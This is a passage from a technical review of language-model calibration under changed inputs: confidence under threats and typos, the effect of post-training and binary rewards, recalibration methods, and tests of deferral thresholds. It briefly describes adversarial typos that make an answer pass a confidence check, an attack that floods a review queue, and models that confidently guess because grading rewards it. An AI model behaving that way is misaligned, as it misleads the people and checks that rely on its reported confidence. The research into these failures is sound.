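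Performance fell most on unanswerable questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro recognized all of them without the instruction but only 15.7% with the threat and the instruction together, while its accuracy on answerable questions hardly changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from near-perfect to 33.3% on the unanswerable questions. The two Claude models resisted the instruction on most tasks, but in the condition with threats, Sonnet lost 20 points and Haiku lost 14 on ambiguous requests, where the right response was to ask for clarification.

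Kumar calls this a collapse of the models' ability to know what they don't know. A simpler explanation is that the models were following instructions. A model told to choose a letter will choose one and be marked wrong, even if it still recognizes that the question has no answer. The models' stated confidence would distinguish the two explanations, but Kumar measured only accuracy. Confidence also matters in practice, because a deferral system can catch an invented answer if the model states 25% confidence in it, but not if it states 95%. Strong models can state low confidence when they don't know the answer, as they usually did on the unknowable questions in the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues.

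Raising the penalty for wrong answers is another form of pressure, but it appears not to change models' stated confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested this on three benchmarks and found that stated confidence, ECE and the Brier score all stayed stable. Confidence should stay stable in this case, because a larger penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. However, the models failed to use that confidence when deciding whether to abstain.

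### Which way confidence moves

Changes in accuracy and mean confidence can be compared directly only in the few experiments that provide both. The confidence figure for GPT-4o mini is estimated from its accuracy and ECE.

| Change to the input | Model | Accuracy (points) | Confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer and distractors added | GPT-4o mini | +39 | about −4 |
| Correct option deleted | GPT-5 | −64 | −12 |
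| Correct option deleted | GPT-4o | −40 | −5 |
| Correct option deleted | Llama 3 8B | −59 | +6 |
| Strongest warning note added | GPT-5 | +1 | −1 |
| Two more rounds of debate | Ten models | 0 (half must lose) | +10 |

Confidence stayed high in every case where accuracy fell steeply. Even GPT-5's confidence fell only 19% as much as its accuracy, compared with about 56% in the life-expectancy test by Michael and colleagues. Confidence also changed little when Chhikara's options made the questions easier, but there this improved calibration. Adding or deleting an option may therefore help or harm an overconfident model's calibration mainly through its effect on accuracy.

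Confidence can also fall too far. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, found that adversarial rewording could lower average stated confidence by up to 30% in models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Lowered confidence in a correct answer causes needless deferral, which an attacker could use to fill a review queue.

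Confidence tracked accuracy best where there was little reason for either to change, as with GPT-5 and the warning notes. None of these experiments shows a model staying calibrated through a large drop in accuracy.

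## Experiments on training, reasoning length and recalibration

Many of the models in these experiments were overconfident even on unaltered inputs. Much of that overconfidence arises in post-training, when developers turn a model that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. Researchers have found several ways to bring confidence closer to accuracy. Fewer of these methods help to rank right answers above wrong ones by confidence, and researchers have tested hardly any of them on altered inputs.

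### Calibration before and after post-training

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text. They score its predictions with log loss, a proper scoring rule, so a model that does well should give each token about the probability with which it occurs. Calibrated token probabilities don't guarantee calibration on exam questions, however. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that the question-answering models of its time, such as Google's T5, were poorly calibrated despite their high accuracy.

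In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, using the probability a model assigned to each option's letter as its confidence. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tasks, even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

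Calibration also depended on the question format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Four years later, GPT-5 also chose "insufficient information" too rarely in the medical test.

Kadavath and colleagues also tested a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and its calibration looked very poor. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 described the same decline in calibration, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite it as evidence that post-training can harm calibration even as accuracy improves. Before post-training, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.007 on part of MMLU,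 a broad multiple-choice exam. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, give this figure as 0.7, which must be a percentage.

A newer model can be better calibrated than an older one even if post-training made its calibration worse. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 gave one group of answers an average probability of 96%, and 93% of them were right. Only 55% of GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right.

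Outside researchers can repeat the before-and-after comparison on open models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) did so for six models on MMLU in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, using the probabilities of the option letters as confidence. In the table, each arrow runs from the base model to the post-trained model in its usual chat format. The skill column is again calculated from the published accuracy and Brier scores.

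| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 69.1% | 0.07 → 0.17 | 0.171 → 0.201 | 0.27 → 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 0.06 → 0.11 | 0.123 → 0.143 | 0.36 → 0.13 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 73.0% | 0.04 → 0.24 | 0.171 → 0.246 | 0.22 → −0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 83.2% | 0.04 → 0.14 | 0.114 → 0.143 | 0.25 → −0.02 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 58.1% | 0.06 → 0.42 | 0.197 → 0.416 | 0.21 → −0.71 |
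| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 0.10 → 0.25 | 0.142 → 0.245 | 0.28 → −0.29 |

Post-training made all six models more accurate and gave all six a worse Brier score. Lost accuracy can't explain any of that rise. The uncertainty term fell in every model, so the whole increase comes from miscalibration and lost resolution. (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe these scores as covering all four options of each question. A score as high as 0.416 is impossible on that basis at 58% accuracy, so the figures must cover the chosen answer alone.)

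The chat format accounted for a small part of the increase in calibration error. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran the post-trained models without it, ECE was on average 0.131 higher than in the base models. Adding the format raised ECE by another 0.027.

Base models are much less well calibrated when they have to state their confidence as a number. In another test, the researchers showed the models each of the four options in turn and asked for the percentage chance that it was right. Since only one option in four is right, a model that always answered 100% would have an ECE of 0.75. The base models scored between 0.17 and 0.52, and the post-trained models between 0.41 and 0.71. Gemma 3 4B, at 0.71, must have given nearly every option a probability close to 100%. The good calibration of base models is therefore mostly limited to their token probabilities, which users of the newest closed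 models can't see.

### Confident wording and right-or-wrong grading

Some post-training steps harm calibration more than others. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model: the base model, a version trained to imitate example answers, and a version further trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. Only the preference-trained version was badly miscalibrated. The proposed explanation is that imitation training still uses log loss, a proper scoring rule, while the preference method's training objective is not one. Fine-tuning doesn't always harm calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024), a study of models that handle images and text, found that after fine-tuning, calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened on.

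One proposed cause of overconfidence is that reward models favor confident wording. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested this by attaching either a high or a low confidence score to the same response and comparing the rewards. Every reward model tested favored the high score, to varying degrees. The comparisons included responses that people had rejected as the worse of two. A language model trained on such rewards gets higher rewards for stating high confidence, whether or not it is right. This is good evidence that the bias exists, but it doesn't show how much of the overconfidence in finished models comes from it.

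Right-or-wrong grading is the other main suspected cause. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, so guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance whenever *p* is above zero. Developers who select for test scores will therefore favor a model that always guesses over an otherwise identical model that says when it is unsure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight prominent benchmarks that grade this way, including MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalizing uncertainty, because they think a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh them.

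This argument explains why models guess, but not why they state high confidence in their guesses. The grading ignores stated confidence, so a model could guess and still state low confidence, as strong models often did in ConfidenceBench.

An experiment by Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, suggests that right-or-wrong rewards can raise stated confidence. They trained Qwen2.5 7B by reinforcement learning on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two documents, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. Judging by the published ECE, average stated confidence rose from about 93% to about 100%, and with an AUROC of 0.50 it was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. There was no reward model, so a preference for confident wording can't have caused the change. However, the experiment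 used one small model, whose confidence was already close to the maximum before training.

Making models more truthful may also cause some loss of calibration. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves that a model that matches the statistics of its training text must sometimes invent facts, even if the text contains no errors. This happens with arbitrary facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Post-training that suppresses such inventions moves the model away from the statistics of the text, so the model may lose some calibration. The proofs concern the calibration of probabilities for whole statements, so the trade-off does not necessarily apply to the confidence that a model states in an answer.

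### Does longer reasoning make models overconfident?

Reasoning could improve calibration if a model catches its mistakes, or worsen it if the model builds a case for a wrong first guess. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) argues for the second possibility with a theory called hypothesis lock-in. In this theory, the opening tokens of the reasoning commit the model to an answer and fix its chance of being right. Each later token is then more likely to agree with that answer, and stated confidence grows as the agreement accumulates. Overconfidence therefore grows with reasoning length, but this conclusion depends on the theory's assumption that reasoning never corrects a wrong start.

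Hiremath and Hiremath tested Llama 3.1 8B on 47 trick questions, such as how many days a frog needs to climb a wall if it slips back every night. They used four prompts to ask for different amounts of reasoning. Mean confidence in the table is the published accuracy plus the published overconfidence.

| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
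| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 |
| Two or three sentences | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 |
| Step by step | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 |
| Several approaches, with checks | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 |

Confidence rose by about three points with reasoning, while accuracy rose by 28 points between the shortest and longest conditions, so overconfidence halved. The model was most overconfident when it didn't reason at all. Only the step-by-step condition showed any sign of drift, and its lower accuracy could be chance because there were so few questions.

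The paper bases its conclusion on ECE instead, which it reports as 0.044, 0.104, 0.050 and 0.015 for the four conditions. These values can't be right, because ECE is never smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, which was at least 0.245 in every condition. Also, only 42% of the replies contained a usable answer and confidence, and the unsure replies may have been the ones excluded. Hiremath and Hiremath also propose a rule that stops the reasoning when stated confidence exceeds a separate estimate of accuracy. They haven't tested it, and in their own data stopping immediately would have given the worst calibration.

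Mei and colleagues studied models that had been through training to reason, and varied the built-in effort setting of two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini. Averaged over the two models, the effect depended on whether the extra effort produced more right answers:

- On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 points from low to high effort and ECE fell by 5.5 points.
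- On StrategyQA, where questions need several implicit steps, neither changed much.
- On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by considerably more.

If a model never learned one of SimpleQA's obscure facts, reasoning can't supply it, though it can produce arguments for a plausible name.

Mei and colleagues then looked only at questions that a model got wrong at every effort level. Accuracy on these is zero, so ECE is the model's average confidence in its wrong answers. From low to high effort, this average rose by seven points for o3-mini and two for Claude. This is the best evidence for something like lock-in, but the analysis leaves out every question on which more effort corrected the error, so it can't show that reasoning harms calibration overall. The increase is still a problem for a deferral system, because errors that remain after longer reasoning become more likely to pass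 the confidence threshold.

The two studies' conclusions differ more than their data. In both, overconfidence shrank where reasoning raised accuracy substantially. Differences in design could explain the remaining disagreement. Hiremath and Hiremath changed the instructions given to a small chat model and used puzzles, which a little reasoning can often solve. Mei and colleagues changed a setting on much stronger models, included questions that reasoning cannot answer, and got usable replies to more than 97% of their questions. The effort results described earlier, from ConfidenceBench and the prediction-market test, are too uncertain to resolve the disagreement.

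None of these experiments altered the questions, and neither study of reasoning length reports AUROC. It remains unclear whether a model that reasons for longer is better at lowering its confidence when a question contains a typo or is missing a fact.

### Temperature scaling, step by step

The oldest repair leaves the model alone and corrects its probabilities afterwards. Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a raw score *z* for each option. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number *T*, the temperature, before turning the scores into probabilities:

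*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

A developer records the model's raw scores on a few hundred questions with known answers, tries different values of the temperature *T*, and keeps the one that gives the lowest log loss or Brier score. The system then divides all later scores by that value. A temperature above 1 spreads the probability more evenly, and a temperature below 1 concentrates it. The highest-scoring option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

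Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and the fitted temperature is 2.5. Dividing the scores by 2.5 is the same as raising each probability to the power 0.4 and rescaling, which gives 0.68 for the top option and 0.11 for each of the others.

Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature of 2.5 largely repaired their RLHF model's calibration on three different tests, which suggests that this round of post-training had inflated the model's probabilities fairly uniformly. They warned that more intensive training might harm calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

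Later results are mixed. *CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) applied temperature scaling to two models on seven tests of language understanding and reasoning. Scaling cut the average ECE of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.15 to 0.07, but that of Qwen3 8B only from 0.26 to 0.24. The Qwen3 result is odd because a high enough temperature makes all the options equally likely, so some lower temperature must bring average confidence down to the model's accuracy. On one test, Qwen3's ECE was still 0.35 after scaling, which suggests that the search didn't try high enough temperatures or that the recorded probabilities had been rounded to 1.

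Temperature scaling corrects confidence values but barely improves how they rank answers because, as explained earlier, strictly increasing corrections preserve order. All these tests used unaltered questions. If a perturbation reduces accuracy without a matching fall in confidence, a temperature fitted on unaltered questions will be too low. Temperature scaling normally uses raw scores or option probabilities, which the newest closed models don't provide, so developers can apply it only to those models' stated confidence.

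*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* also used decision trees that took features of the question as well as the model's probability, and found that they helped across its tests. Unlike temperature scaling, such corrections can change how answers rank by confidence.

### The Brier score as part of the reward

If right-or-wrong rewards encourage overconfidence, a developer can change the reward. In the method of Damani and colleagues, the model reasons, answers, reflects on its uncertainty and states a confidence *q*. With *y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

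*R* = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

The training reward is the usual right-or-wrong reward (1 or 0) minus the Brier score of the model's stated confidence in that answer. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81. A wrong answer at 10% confidence loses only 0.01.

A model gains nothing under this reward by giving answers it knows to be wrong at zero confidence, although such answers carry no penalty. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states confidence *q*, the expected reward is *p* − (*p* − *q*)² − *p*(1 − *p*). This is highest at *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². Because *p*² grows with *p*, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. Log loss would not work in place of the Brier score. With honest confidence, an answer with an even chance of being right would have an expected reward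 of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence. Earlier methods that rewarded calibration alone had the same weakness.

Damani and colleagues compared this reward with the right-or-wrong one on HotpotQA, then tested the trained models on six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. They also tried a classifier, a second model of the same size trained to predict whether the first one's answers were right. Each cell gives the HotpotQA result, then the average over the other six sets.

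| Training | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% / 53.3% | 0.53 / 0.41 | 0.53 / 0.40 | 0.54 / 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.37 / 0.46 | 0.37 / 0.46 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward plus classifier | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.07 / 0.24 | 0.66 / 0.58 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% / 56.2% | 0.21 / 0.21 | 0.03 / 0.21 | 0.69 / 0.68 |

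The right-or-wrong reward appeared to improve calibration on HotpotQA, but only because accuracy rose closer to the model's confidence of 100%. On the other datasets, accuracy barely changed and calibration got worse. The new reward improved both calibration and ranking on all the datasets, with almost no loss of accuracy. On questions outside HotpotQA, the model trained with it had an ECE of 0.21, half that of the base model but still too high to set a confidence threshold. When asked one of those questions repeatedly, it sometimes gave contradictory answers with high confidence.

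Training on mathematics gave similar results. On mathematical problems, ECE fell from 0.39 to 0.10 and AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.67. On other subjects, ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.25 and AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.60. Training the model beforehand on 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis improved calibration further, but reduced accuracy on the other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than the extra reflection. Without the written analysis, the model trained with the Brier score still had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA. Adding the analysis to the model trained on correctness alone lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

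Damani and colleagues tested this repair on one kind of altered input. They removed one or both of the necessary documents from two thirds of the HotpotQA questions, so the model had to detect when evidence was missing. But they had also trained the model on questions altered this way. Their averages combine complete and incomplete questions, so they don't show how far confidence fell when documents were missing. The experiment included no typos, misleading claims or pressure from a user. When Yadav and colleagues trained LLaDA on typos, as described earlier, its ranking improved more than its ECE.

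An older method trains the model to predict, before it answers, whether it will be right. Kadavath and colleagues trained their 52-billion-parameter model to do this on trivia questions. Its predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 and a Brier score of 0.15 on new trivia questions, but 0.61 and 0.43 on a story-completion test. Training on one subject thus transferred poorly to another, much as it did for Damani's group three years later. After the researchers added story completion, arithmetic and programming to the training data, the story-completion figures improved to 0.85 and 0.11. The predictions also rose when the researchers added a relevant document or a correct hint, and responded appropriately to misleading hints.

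### Lowering confidence when distractors sway the model

Jawad and Caragea's method, CaliDist, corrects a model's confidence based on how the model responds to distractors. It assumes that a model that changes its answer when someone suggests another is less likely to have been right. This held for the four models they checked, whose accuracy was often above 80% or 90% on questions where distractors had little effect and fell sharply as the effect grew.

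The method is for tasks with a fixed list of labels. After the model answers, the system asks the same question again with a distractor that points to one of the labels the model didn't choose, and repeats this for each of the others. A distractor may be an assertion ("Wikipedia claims the answer is …"), a question that suggests another answer, or a misleading sentence inserted into the text that the model has to judge. From the *k* new replies, the system computes two quantities:

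- *μ*, the sum of the confidences of the replies that changed the answer, divided by *k*
- *δ*, the absolute difference between the original confidence and the average confidence of the new replies

The reliability score is (1 − *μ*)/*δ*, with a tiny constant added to *δ* to avoid division by zero. The system rescales this score to a number *λ* that runs from 0 to 10 on 200 labelled examples. Finally it multiplies the original confidence by

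1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(*λ* − *α*)))

where *α* and *β* are the values that give the lowest Brier score on those examples.

For example, a model gives an answer with a confidence of 0.95 and then sees two distractors. With one, it changes its answer, with a confidence of 0.80. With the other, it keeps its answer, with a confidence of 0.90. Then *μ* is 0.40, *δ* is 0.10, and the reliability score is 6. If this score becomes a *λ* of 2 when rescaled to between 0 and 10, and *α* is 3 and *β* is 1, the multiplier is 0.27 and the confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.26. An answer with the same initial confidence but a *λ* of 8 would end with a confidence of 0.94.

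Jawad and Caragea report that CaliDist reduced ECE from 0.23 to 0.07 on average, but it had a large advantage over temperature scaling only on Qwen3 8B, where temperature scaling failed as described above. For Llama 3.1 8B, CaliDist's average Brier score was 0.180 or 0.181, depending on the type of distractor, compared with 0.182 for temperature scaling.

CaliDist can improve the ranking because it gathers new information about each answer. The published AUROC figures cover only Qwen3 8B on four tests, where the range rose from 0.54–0.70 to 0.64–0.78. This is an advantage over temperature scaling if it holds for other models.

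CaliDist did much less for the stated confidence of closed models. With token probabilities, it cut the average ECE of GPT-4o mini from 0.21 to between 0.03 and 0.04. With stated confidence, ECE went from 0.12 to between 0.11 and 0.12. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the same contrast. On one test, its ECE for stated confidence was 0.226 both before and after the correction, with every choice of distractors. The model was right about 90% of the time on that test, so an ECE that large must come mainly from underconfidence. CaliDist can't fix underconfidence, because its multiplier is never greater than 1.

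CaliDist perturbs inputs to compute its correction, but Jawad and Caragea scored the corrected confidence on the original questions. Their results therefore don't show whether CaliDist would keep a model calibrated if a user's own message contained a misleading claim. The model's first answer might then already be the wrong one that the claim suggested, and further distractors might or might not change it.

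### Asking about the answer in a different way

Two repairs change only how a model is asked for its confidence. To test one of them, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed post-trained models the same answers either as their own previous replies or as part of the user's message. The models' stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answers were presented as their own. Presenting the answers as the user's reduced ECE by 0.18 and the Brier score by 0.20.

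These gains probably overstate what an operator would see. The researchers again used all four options of each question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and lowering confidence on every answer would improve the results. The answers a model chooses are right much more often. The reported measures are ECE, the Brier score and average confidence, which don't show whether the model got better at ranking right answers above wrong ones by confidence. The researchers also left the questions unaltered.

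Mei and colleagues instead gave the reasoning and answer to a fresh session of the model and asked how likely the answer was to be right. A neutral request slightly increased average ECE. Telling the model to find flaws in the reasoning reduced it, most of all on SimpleQA. Calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best calibrated at the start, became more overconfident. This test also used unaltered questions and didn't measure the ranking. A developer would have to try the method on each new model before relying on it, since the same instruction raised confidence in some models and lowered it in others.

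## Trials of deferral systems when inputs change

Researchers have rarely tested repairs for overconfidence on altered inputs, but several have tested whole deferral systems on them and counted the errors in the final answers. Those errors have three main causes. A wrong answer can have a confidence above the threshold, so the system does not defer it. The fallback, the person or stronger model that handles deferred cases, can make the same error. The operator may also have set the threshold on data unlike the cases that now arrive. The first cause calls for confidence that ranks answers better, the second for a different fallback, and the third for newly labelled data.

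### What a promise of 95% accuracy requires

Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested deferral with Jev and five versions of Laya, an open-weight decision model. Decision models, like those in Delaunay's typo tests, are specialised tools, not frontier chatbots, and the multilingual version of Laya has just 322 million parameters. Most of the tests used MASSIVE, a collection of requests to a voice assistant. For each request, the model had to pick what the user wanted from five options. On unaltered requests, Jev was right 94.7% of the time in Portuguese and 96.2% in English, with an ECE of about 0.02 in both.

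An operator of such a system might promise that at least 95% of the accepted answers are right. To choose a threshold, the operator labels a sample of cases. The obvious method is to take the lowest threshold at which 95% of the accepted answers in the sample were right, which Brom calls a point estimate. Because this method accepts as many answers as the sample allows, accuracy in the sample tends to be barely 95%, and the true accuracy is about as likely to be below 95% as above it.

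Learn then Test, a method from Angelopoulos and colleagues, requires stronger evidence. It starts at the strictest threshold and counts the accepted answers (*n*) and how many of them are correct (*c*). It then computes the probability that a system with a true accuracy of exactly 95% would get *c* or more right out of *n*. If that probability is 5% or less, the threshold passes and the method tries the next lower one. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed.

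Suppose the target is 95% accuracy and a threshold accepts 200 answers. The point estimate meets the target with 190 right answers, but Learn then Test requires 196. A system with 95% accuracy would get 195 or more right 6.2% of the time, which is above the method's 5% limit, and 196 or more right 2.6% of the time. Even with no errors, a threshold needs at least 59 accepted answers to pass, or 299 if the target is 99%. Learn then Test guarantees that at most 5% of samples will lead to a threshold that falls short of the target, as long as future cases resemble the sample.

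To check this, Brom treated a set of about 2,000 labelled cases as the whole population and repeatedly drew samples from it, usually of 1,000 cases. Brom set a threshold from each sample and computed the true accuracy of the answers that the threshold accepted in the full set. For each of 190 combinations of model, data and target, the guarantee failed if clearly more than 5% of the thresholds missed the target accuracy. It failed in 147 combinations with point estimates and in none with Learn then Test.

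| Model | Combinations | Thresholds that fell short, point estimate | Thresholds that fell short, Learn then Test | Answers accepted per 1,000, point estimate | Answers accepted per 1,000, Learn then Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 18 | 29.0% | 1.2% | 659 | 478 |
| Laya as released | 82 | 47.7% | 1.0% | 277 | 89 |
| Laya with further training | 90 | 32.1% | 1.7% | 737 | 652 |

The last two columns matter because a system that defers every case cannot violate its guarantee. Laya as released met its guarantees under Learn then Test by deferring an average of 91% of cases, which leaves little reason to use it.

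### When new cases differ from the sample

The guarantee covers only cases like those in the sample, and small differences can void it. Brom applied thresholds from the original samples to about 3,000 further requests in each language, drawn from other parts of MASSIVE. Even Learn then Test failed in two of six cases. One version of Laya was right on 97.5% of the original requests but 96.5% of the new ones, and this drop caused 30% of its certified thresholds to miss a 99% target. Another version was about equally accurate on both sets, but it ranked the new requests differently by confidence, and 6.1% of its thresholds missed a 95% target.

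A change of language did far more harm. MASSIVE contains the same requests in 52 locales (combinations of language and region). Brom set Jev's thresholds on American English with a target of 95% and applied them to the other 51 locales. They met the target in 8. In the other 43, between 31% and 100% of the thresholds fell short, and Learn then Test did no better than point estimates.

Jev was well calibrated in every locale, with an ECE between 0.009 and 0.030. It still missed the 95% accuracy target in some locales because its margin in English was small. In English, Jev could accept more than 99% of requests and be right on 96.2% of them, 1.2 points above the target. It missed the target in every locale where its accuracy was at least 1.2 points lower than in English, and met it in all the others.

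Even a calibrated model can fail in this way. Suppose that in English 90% of a model's answers have a 98% chance of being right, the other 10% have a 70% chance, and the model's confidence matches these chances exactly. Overall accuracy is 95.2%, so an operator who has promised 95% can accept every answer. If 20% of the answers in Welsh are of the harder kind, accuracy there is 92.4%, although the model is still perfectly calibrated. The promise is about average accuracy, so whether the operator can keep it depends on the mix of easy and hard answers. An operator who accepted only answers with at least 95% confidence, as Chow's rule would require if an error were 20 times as bad as a check, would have deferred the harder answers in both languages. That system would be safer as long as calibration held, but it would send the reviewer a tenth of the English requests, all of which the operator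 could have accepted without breaking the promise.

Brom also set separate thresholds for Laya in each locale. The version of Laya trained further on Portuguese met its target in 9 of 51 locales when Brom used point estimates, and in 20 when he used Learn then Test. Each locale had only 1,000 test requests, so some of the remaining failures may be due to chance.

### Typos that barely change accuracy

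Typing errors had a similar effect. Brom added keyboard typos to 5%, 10% or 20% of the words, sometimes along with swapped words, missing accents and lost punctuation. Jev's accuracy fell by 0.7 to 2.2 points on average. Thresholds set on clean text then failed to meet the 95% guarantee in 9 of 12 conditions, where 13% to 81% of them fell short. The further-trained Laya lost 2.4 to 5.7 points, and its thresholds failed to meet the guarantee in 11 of 12 conditions, where nearly all of them fell short. Learn then Test again gave no protection because the sample contained no typos.

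Adding typos to a set of news headlines lowered Jev's accuracy by half a point, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Yet half of the thresholds set for a 90% target missed it, as did a fifth of those set for a 95% target. A developer who compared only overall accuracy would have overlooked these failures.

Brom then searched for the most harmful typos instead of adding random ones. Just one of these typos changed the further-trained Laya's answer on 27.5% of 200 Portuguese requests. High confidence on the clean request did not mean the answer would withstand a typo, because the answers that changed had a median confidence of 0.9999 beforehand. Confidence after the typo varied. When "open temperature" became "open temprature", Laya switched from a weather query to playing music, but its confidence was only 0.33, so a strict threshold would have caught the error. Laya mistook a misspelled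 question about cat groomers for a request to play a game, with a confidence of 0.92. Brom did not run this attack on Jev.

When Brom added random errors to half of Laya's training requests, accuracy on noisy Portuguese text rose from 93.0% to 94.6%, with no loss on clean text. Accuracy on noisy English text rose by 0.8 points. The Portuguese figure is still below the promised 95%, so a threshold that was set on clean text and accepts nearly everything would probably still miss it. The operator also needs to include typos in the labelled sample.

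Fresh labels helped more when the requests changed over time. Brom simulated streams of 9,000 requests in which new topics appeared partway through or certain labels swapped meanings. If neither the model nor the threshold changed, accuracy among accepted answers was below 95% in 94% to 96% of the later blocks of 500 requests. Rerunning Learn then Test on recent labels after every block cut that share to 37% with new topics and 21% with swapped labels. This did better than every method that retrained the model, but it needed labels for 302 of every 1,000 requests with new topics and 572 with swapped labels.

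Sometimes no confidence threshold makes the accepted answers accurate enough. On LIAR2, where the model rates the truth of political claims on a six-level scale from the text alone, Jev was right on only 45% of its 20 most confident answers. Every method that Brom tried therefore accepted no answers. Merging the six ratings into "false side" and "true side" made 95% to 97% of the 100 most confident answers right, so an operator could promise 90% accuracy on a small share of the claims, but only for this easier question.

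### Noise in an image cascade

Brom's system had no fallback model, so its results don't cover noise that affects the stronger model as well. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026) studied this with images in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*. A small network classified each picture and passed it to a larger one if its confidence was below 0.7. They had trained the small network on clean pictures only, to be confident when right and unsure when wrong. On a ten-category collection, the cascade was right 92.2% of the time.

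Deferral quality was scored on a scale where 0 means no better than deferring at random and 1 means ideal deferral. The score was 0.686 on clean pictures and fell to about 0.35 when random noise was added. At the mildest noise level, the large network was still right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for the small one, but the cascade often failed to pass pictures to it.

The published figures conflict, so the exact loss is uncertain. The cascade's reported accuracy under noise is 58% or less, lower than either network's at the mildest noise level. Deferral would have to be worse than random to produce that result, but a score of 0.35 is better than random.

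On a dataset with 100 categories, both networks, including the fallback, were right less than 10% of the time under severe noise, so no way of choosing between them could have helped.

When noise, blur or snow built up gradually over 30 frames, the cascade deferred less as it became less accurate. On the ten-category dataset, accuracy fell from 92.2% to 80–85%, while the share of images passed to the large network fell from 50.5% to 34–39%. The answers also changed less from frame to frame. An operator watching only the length of the review queue and the steadiness of the answers would have thought the system was improving.

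Cascades of language models can fail in the same ways, because a language model's confidence can also stay high when its input gets worse, as LLaDA's did on misspelled math problems. The effect may be smaller in language models, since they are trained on a lot of misspelled text, whereas the image networks were trained only on clean pictures. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, typos lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 by only three to six points.

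### A fast judge that escalates when unsure

Deferral can work well when the first model's confidence is informative and the operator has suitable labels. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, used Jev to decide which of two answers to a prompt was better. Jev compared each pair in both orders, and the system averaged the two results. If the averaged confidence was below a threshold, GPT-6 Astra, at low reasoning effort, decided instead.

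The researchers chose a threshold of 0.9 on 96 labelled pairs before seeing any test results. On 1,610 other pairs, the system deferred 31.5% of the decisions and was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone. It cost 41% as much as GPT-6 alone. The system could be more accurate than GPT-6 because the two models made different mistakes, and Jev made most of its mistakes at low confidence.

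The system then ran live on 570 pairs from two new sets of hard questions, with a threshold chosen for each set on 100 labelled pairs. Jev alone was right 76.1% of the time. The system matched GPT-6's 90.2%, but only by deferring 74% of the pairs.

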